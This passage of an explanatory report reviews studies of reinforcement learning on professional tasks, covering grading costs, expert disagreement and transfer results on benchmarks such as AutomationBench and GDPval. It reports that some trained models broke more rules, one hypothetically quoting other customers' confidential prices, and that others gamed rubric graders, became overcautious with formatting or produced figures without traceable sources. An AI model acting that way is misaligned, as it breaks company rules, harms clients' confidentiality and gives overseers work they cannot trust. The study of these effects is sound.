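
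Automatic grading is cheaper, but its cost is not negligible when a policy makes millions of attempts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model, and grading took 12.7% of that, or about $330,000. The cost also depends on the judge. Marking half of ProfBench's answers would cost up to $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.70 with the chosen version of GPT-OSS-120B, which did equally well after the benchmark deducted points for bias.

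### Who decides when experts disagree?

A judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other. When two experts give opposite verdicts, a judge that sides with either one still agrees with one of them. GDPval's experts disagreed with each other by 29.2 points on average, so the best possible judge would disagree with them by at least half that, 14.6 points. Its agreement with experts could therefore reach 85.4% at most, compared with 70.8% between experts. To get near that limit, the judge would have to give the verdict that most experts favour, which may be wrong.

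The way to settle a disagreement depends on its cause. If two managers disagree about whether the contract price is $200,000, one of them has misread the file. If they disagree about whether an account manager may offer 15% without approval, the sales director can decide, because it is her rule. But if they disagree about whether the hospital would respond better to a call or a discount, her rank doesn't make her prediction right. In that case, the grader should accept either recommendation and check whether the memo supports it with evidence from the file.

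Averaging the managers' marks would hide which of these disagreements had occurred, so it is better to keep each person's verdict and record who settled the dispute and why. The account manager then has to re-mark any test memos the ruling affects. Otherwise, a judge that followed the new rule would appear to have become less accurate.

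## Does training on such tasks improve professional work?

A grader can pass every test before training, yet training a model against it may still do little to improve the model's professional work. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare the model's work before and after training, preferably with a different grader. Mehta and Chen trained a separate copy of Nemotron 3.5 Super on each of five sets of tasks that Surge AI's experts had written, then compared each copy with the original on the same tests, with the same tools and settings.

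The original model was already capable. NVIDIA's report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes earlier reinforcement learning that included finance tasks such as searching company filings, so the comparison measures what one more dataset adds.

### Five datasets, one at a time

These are six of the twelve main results:

| Training tasks | Test | Before | After | Who graded the test |
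|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work in simulated companies | AutomationBench | 14.8% | 27.5% | Programs |
| Office work in simulated companies | HANDBOOK.md (Surge AI) | 54.8% | 67.6% | The judge model used in training |
| Questions about PDF documents | GDP.pdf (Surge AI) | 10.4% | 24.2% | The judge model used in training |
| Reading values off charts | Chartography (Surge AI) | 39.4% | 50.6% | The judge model used in training |
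| Single requests with many requirements | MultiChallenge | 58.3% | 66.6% | Another company's model |
| Changes to software | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | Hidden tests |

Surge AI sells such training tasks and built four of the twelve tests. The gains averaged 11.5 points on those four and 7.0 on the other eight. Surge AI's tests probably resemble its training tasks more closely than the others do, so a company whose work differs from those tasks should expect a gain closer to 7.0 points.

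AutomationBench gives the best evidence about office work. Another group built it, and programs check the results, so the gain of 12.7 points (95% interval 9.3 to 16.2) can't be explained by the model learning to please a judge. The trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, partly because a task counts as completed only if every check passes.

The model mostly learned to look for relevant information before acting. The share of tasks in which it opened neither the inbox nor Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. It met 67.9% of the requirements that appeared only in those messages, up from 26.6%. In the task about statements for clients who owed money, the model read the company's policy after training and sent only the statement that the policy allowed.

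MultiChallenge tests whether a model uses what a user said earlier in a conversation. In one conversation, a user with high blood pressure says they hope to lose weight, and later asks for a week of workouts to share with a friend who has asthma and wants to gain muscle. The original model took the user's weight-loss goal into account in none of its eight attempts, while the trained model did so in five of eight, although it had been trained only on single-message requests.

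On the eleven tests with records, the trained copies also wrote between 1.2 and 2.1 times as much text per attempt. Part of the improvement therefore depends on longer output, which a company would pay for each time it used the model. Mehta and Chen trained on each dataset only once, so their intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### Finding facts without keeping rules

The copy trained on PDF documents never used office software in that training, but its score on AutomationBench rose from 13.5% to 21.5%. One task was to convert invoices to dollars at the most recent rates available and log them in the company's tracker. The original model failed to find the tracker, used exchange rates from memory and logged wrong amounts in a new spreadsheet. The document-trained model found the tracker, which also contained exchange rates with their dates. Its training had rewarded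 looking values up, and it continued to do so with different tools.

However, the document-trained model also broke more rules. The share of tasks in which it broke at least one rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, while for the copy trained on office work the share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. Chance would not easily explain either change. The difference probably comes from the rewards. The office tasks had prohibitions, and an attempt that broke one could lose its whole reward. The document tasks required correct values, and reading a PDF gives a model few chances to do harm. The document-trained model may also have broken more rules because it got further with each task, which gave it more chances to break them.

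A company that trained a model only to find facts for renewal memos could get a similar result. The model would be more likely to find the lowest-price clauses in other customers' contracts, and it might then quote those customers' prices to the hospital.

### Results that did not move

Several gains disappeared when the conditions changed. The chart-trained copy gained 11.2 points on Chartography when it could run code and enlarge parts of the chart, but 0.2 points without those tools, because it had learned to measure the marks with a program instead of estimating them by eye. Its scores also stayed about the same on two tests of reading text in images and on another set of chart questions, all without tools.

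The coding copy's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 73.3% to 72.8%. On software projects that Surge AI had kept out of training, its score rose 8.6 points at the reasoning effort used in training, but only 2.4 points at full effort, with an interval that includes zero. Its gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6 when Mehta and Chen ran the model in different software.

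Training can also make a model too cautious about its grader. The copy trained on requests with many requirements began to avoid formatting that a strict checker might reject, and used unrequested bold text in 5.8% of answers instead of 17.1%. But when a request required each line to be indented further than the last, it complied in 33.3% of attempts, down from 56.9%. It often put the lines inside a code block, whose unindented markers broke the pattern.

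### Four other training studies

Other researchers have tested different models, tasks and graders. One of these projects comes from Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceHarness*, who trained a model to write financial research reports. The main results are:

| Study and who ran it | Test | Before | After | Test grader compared with training grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft (Surge AI) | Unseen tasks at the same fictional company | 25.4% | 36.8% | Same kind: a model applying experts' rubrics |
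| Agent-R² (Zhejiang University and Baidu) | GDPval | 32.4% | 51.0% | Different model and different rubrics |
| Bansal and colleagues (Vanguard) | Finding an answer in the first three results | 71.9% | 74.0% | A fixed check, similar to part of the reward |
| FinanceHarness (Google and UCLA) | Financial research questions | 32.4% | 32.8% | Same judge, different questions and rubrics |

Surge AI's two studies report some of the larger gains, which is a reason for caution because the company is the only one of these organisations whose main business is selling training data. However, Agent-R² had the largest gain.

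In the Corecraft study, Mehta and colleagues trained the open model GLM 4.6 for one pass through the customer-support tasks, then used other groups' tests to see whether the skill carried over. Its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on a customer-service test that takes place in a different shop. On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 applications and grades them by what the agent did, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The model completed 19 Toolathlon tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training, which would matter to a company that needs the same job done reliably.

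Mehta and colleagues believe the environment's expert-written rubrics and realism helped. They didn't train the model on a simpler or less realistic version for comparison, so any practice with tools might have produced much of the gain.

### Better advice, or more finished files?

In the Agent-R² study, Pan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. The model first imitated Claude Opus 4.5's work on about 3,000 tasks, which raised its GDPval score from 32.4% to 45.3%. Reinforcement learning on another 1,000 tasks then raised the score to 51.0%, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from imitation. Without rubrics in the reward, reinforcement learning still reached 49.5%, which means the rubrics added 1.5 points.

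Gemini 3.1 Pro produced these scores by marking the files against GDPval's rubrics. They don't mean that the small model matched human professionals half the time. A second judge gave the small model similar scores, and both judges ranked it above a much larger Qwen model in each of three repeats.

The second stage also made the model finish more tasks. It produced a file in 90.9% of them after reinforcement learning, up from 78.2% after imitation. If unfinished tasks score zero, finished tasks averaged about 58% before the second stage (45.3/0.782) and 56% after it (51.0/0.909). Finishing more tasks could therefore account for the whole gain from reinforcement learning. However, the additional tasks may have been harder, which would lower the average. On tasks that both versions finished, the judge preferred the later version more often.

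The model's habits changed a great deal over the two stages:

| | Original | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked its finished file again | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Wrote the file straight after an error it had not fixed | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Figures in the file that were traceable to a source | 31.2% | 34.6% | 38.8% |

By the end, the model almost always reread its work, but more than 60% of its figures had no traceable source. A sales director who received a renewal memo like that would have to check most of the numbers herself.

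Bansal and colleagues tested more narrowly whether rewording a question helps a search system find the answer. They also checked whether better searches led to better answers, using two judge models that were not used in training and did not see the experts' rubric. With three search results, the average mark was 7.43 out of 10 after training without the rubric and about 7.55 after training with it. Both judges gave higher marks after training with the rubric, so the gain probably isn't just a quirk of the training judge. But the gain is small, and the questions covered general knowledge and had known answers.

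### Evidence found and events foreseen

FinanceHarness comes closest to separating research from judgement. Xiao and colleagues wrote a test of 400 questions that a financial analyst might ask, each with a cutoff date. The model can search only articles published by that date. Some rubric criteria cover facts that it could have found, and others cover what happened afterwards. A judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The researchers compared three versions of one model:

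| | Facts available at the time | Later events anticipated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a search tool | 36.1% | 8.7% | 25.3% |
| With financial tools and set workflows | 45.7% | 11.8% | 32.4% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 46.2% | 12.1% | 32.8% |

Xiao and colleagues found that better tools and procedures added 7.1 points, and training added 0.4. The standard error of the overall score is 0.8, so the training gain may be zero. These results suggest that a company with a limited budget might do better to improve the model's tools first.

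This is only weak evidence that training can't work. The researchers used just 172 training questions, all machine-generated, while Surge AI used 1,000 expert-written tasks for Corecraft. The low scores for later events also partly reflect luck.

### Work that people judged

None of the five training studies had a client or supervisor judge the work. Some benchmarks use human judges, but they test finished commercial models, which differ in size, data and many kinds of training. Their scores measure how good the models have become, but not how much training on professional tasks contributed.

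GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Early results varied widely by file type. The Decoder (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides. The plain-text tasks may have been harder, or good formatting may have helped the model on the other files. Either explanation is a concern for someone who wants a short memo with sound advice.

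The same GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives their total as more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is whether a paying client would accept it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists Claude Fable 5 as the best model, at 16.1%. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%.

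The best score on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, or from about 6 projects to about 39 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have come out since. OpenAI says that Astra handles the most demanding professional work with unmatched judgement, but this is a company's description of its own product.

GPT-5.5's two scores differ so much partly because the projects are longer and many need 3D models or video. The gap also shows that a high score in one kind of work doesn't guarantee a high score in another. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks along with APEX-Agents, a third test of digital work. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could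 do a whole job. In the renewal case, for example, much of the job is discovering that the hospital matters to a larger bid.

The largest set of human judgements comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI work on over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from a US government list of occupations. Mertens and colleagues found that AI mostly improved continuously across many tasks, rather than in sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. The evaluators know the work but, unlike clients, don't have to live with the consequences.

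### Do skills spread to what nobody can grade?

The optimistic view is that training on the gradable parts of a job improves the rest of it. A model that reads the inbox, keeps track of earlier details and checks its figures has more facts on which to base good advice. The document-trained model's gains in office software and the Corecraft results on Toolathlon support this view. Mehta and Chen add a smaller result from a test with only 14 requests that had requirements the user hadn't stated outright. The share of answers meeting every criterion on those requests rose from 13.4% to 31.3%.

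The broad improvement that Mertens and colleagues found also fits this view. If models improved only where a program could check the answer, their progress would probably be more uneven. But bigger models and better training text could also produce broad improvement.

FinanceHarness also offers some support. The tools and workflows that helped the model find facts also raised its score for anticipating events, from 8.7% to 11.8%. Across the 18 systems in the main comparison, scores for finding facts and anticipating events have a correlation of about 0.6. Some of the new tools were for valuation and for thinking through scenarios, so the extra facts may not explain the whole increase.

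Sceptics can reply that nearly all of this transfer is from one gradable task to another. AutomationBench and Toolathlon use different software from the training tasks, but their tasks also have right answers. A model that finds more facts doesn't necessarily predict later events better. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on facts, 47.5% against 46.8%, and much lower on later events, 8.0% against 12.8%. Training on the gradable parts of a task can even make the whole worse. The medical model met more of its rubric's criteria after training, but other judges preferred the original model's answers. The document-trained model's rule-breaking is a milder example.

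The strongest evidence against the sceptics is the earlier experiment on research plans, in which experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals. Judging a plan takes more than checking facts. But the training directly rewarded plans that met criteria for a good plan, so the result doesn't show that rewarding only fact-finding improves judgement.

The evidence so far shows that training improves how models find information, use tools and check their work, and how well they follow rules when the reward penalises violations. Whether training improves judgement is still largely untested. FinanceHarness doesn't resolve this, because training barely improved the model's fact-finding, leaving little new skill to transfer.

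A better experiment would give the original and trained models the same complete list of facts, then have experienced account managers compare their recommendations without knowing which model wrote which. If the managers preferred the trained model's recommendations, it must have weighed the facts better. If they preferred them only when both models had to find the facts themselves, the gain would come from better research. That would still be valuable in the hospital's case, where missing the lowest-price clauses would be an expensive mistake. But it wouldn't help the sales director choose between a telephone call and a promised repair once she knew everything in the file.
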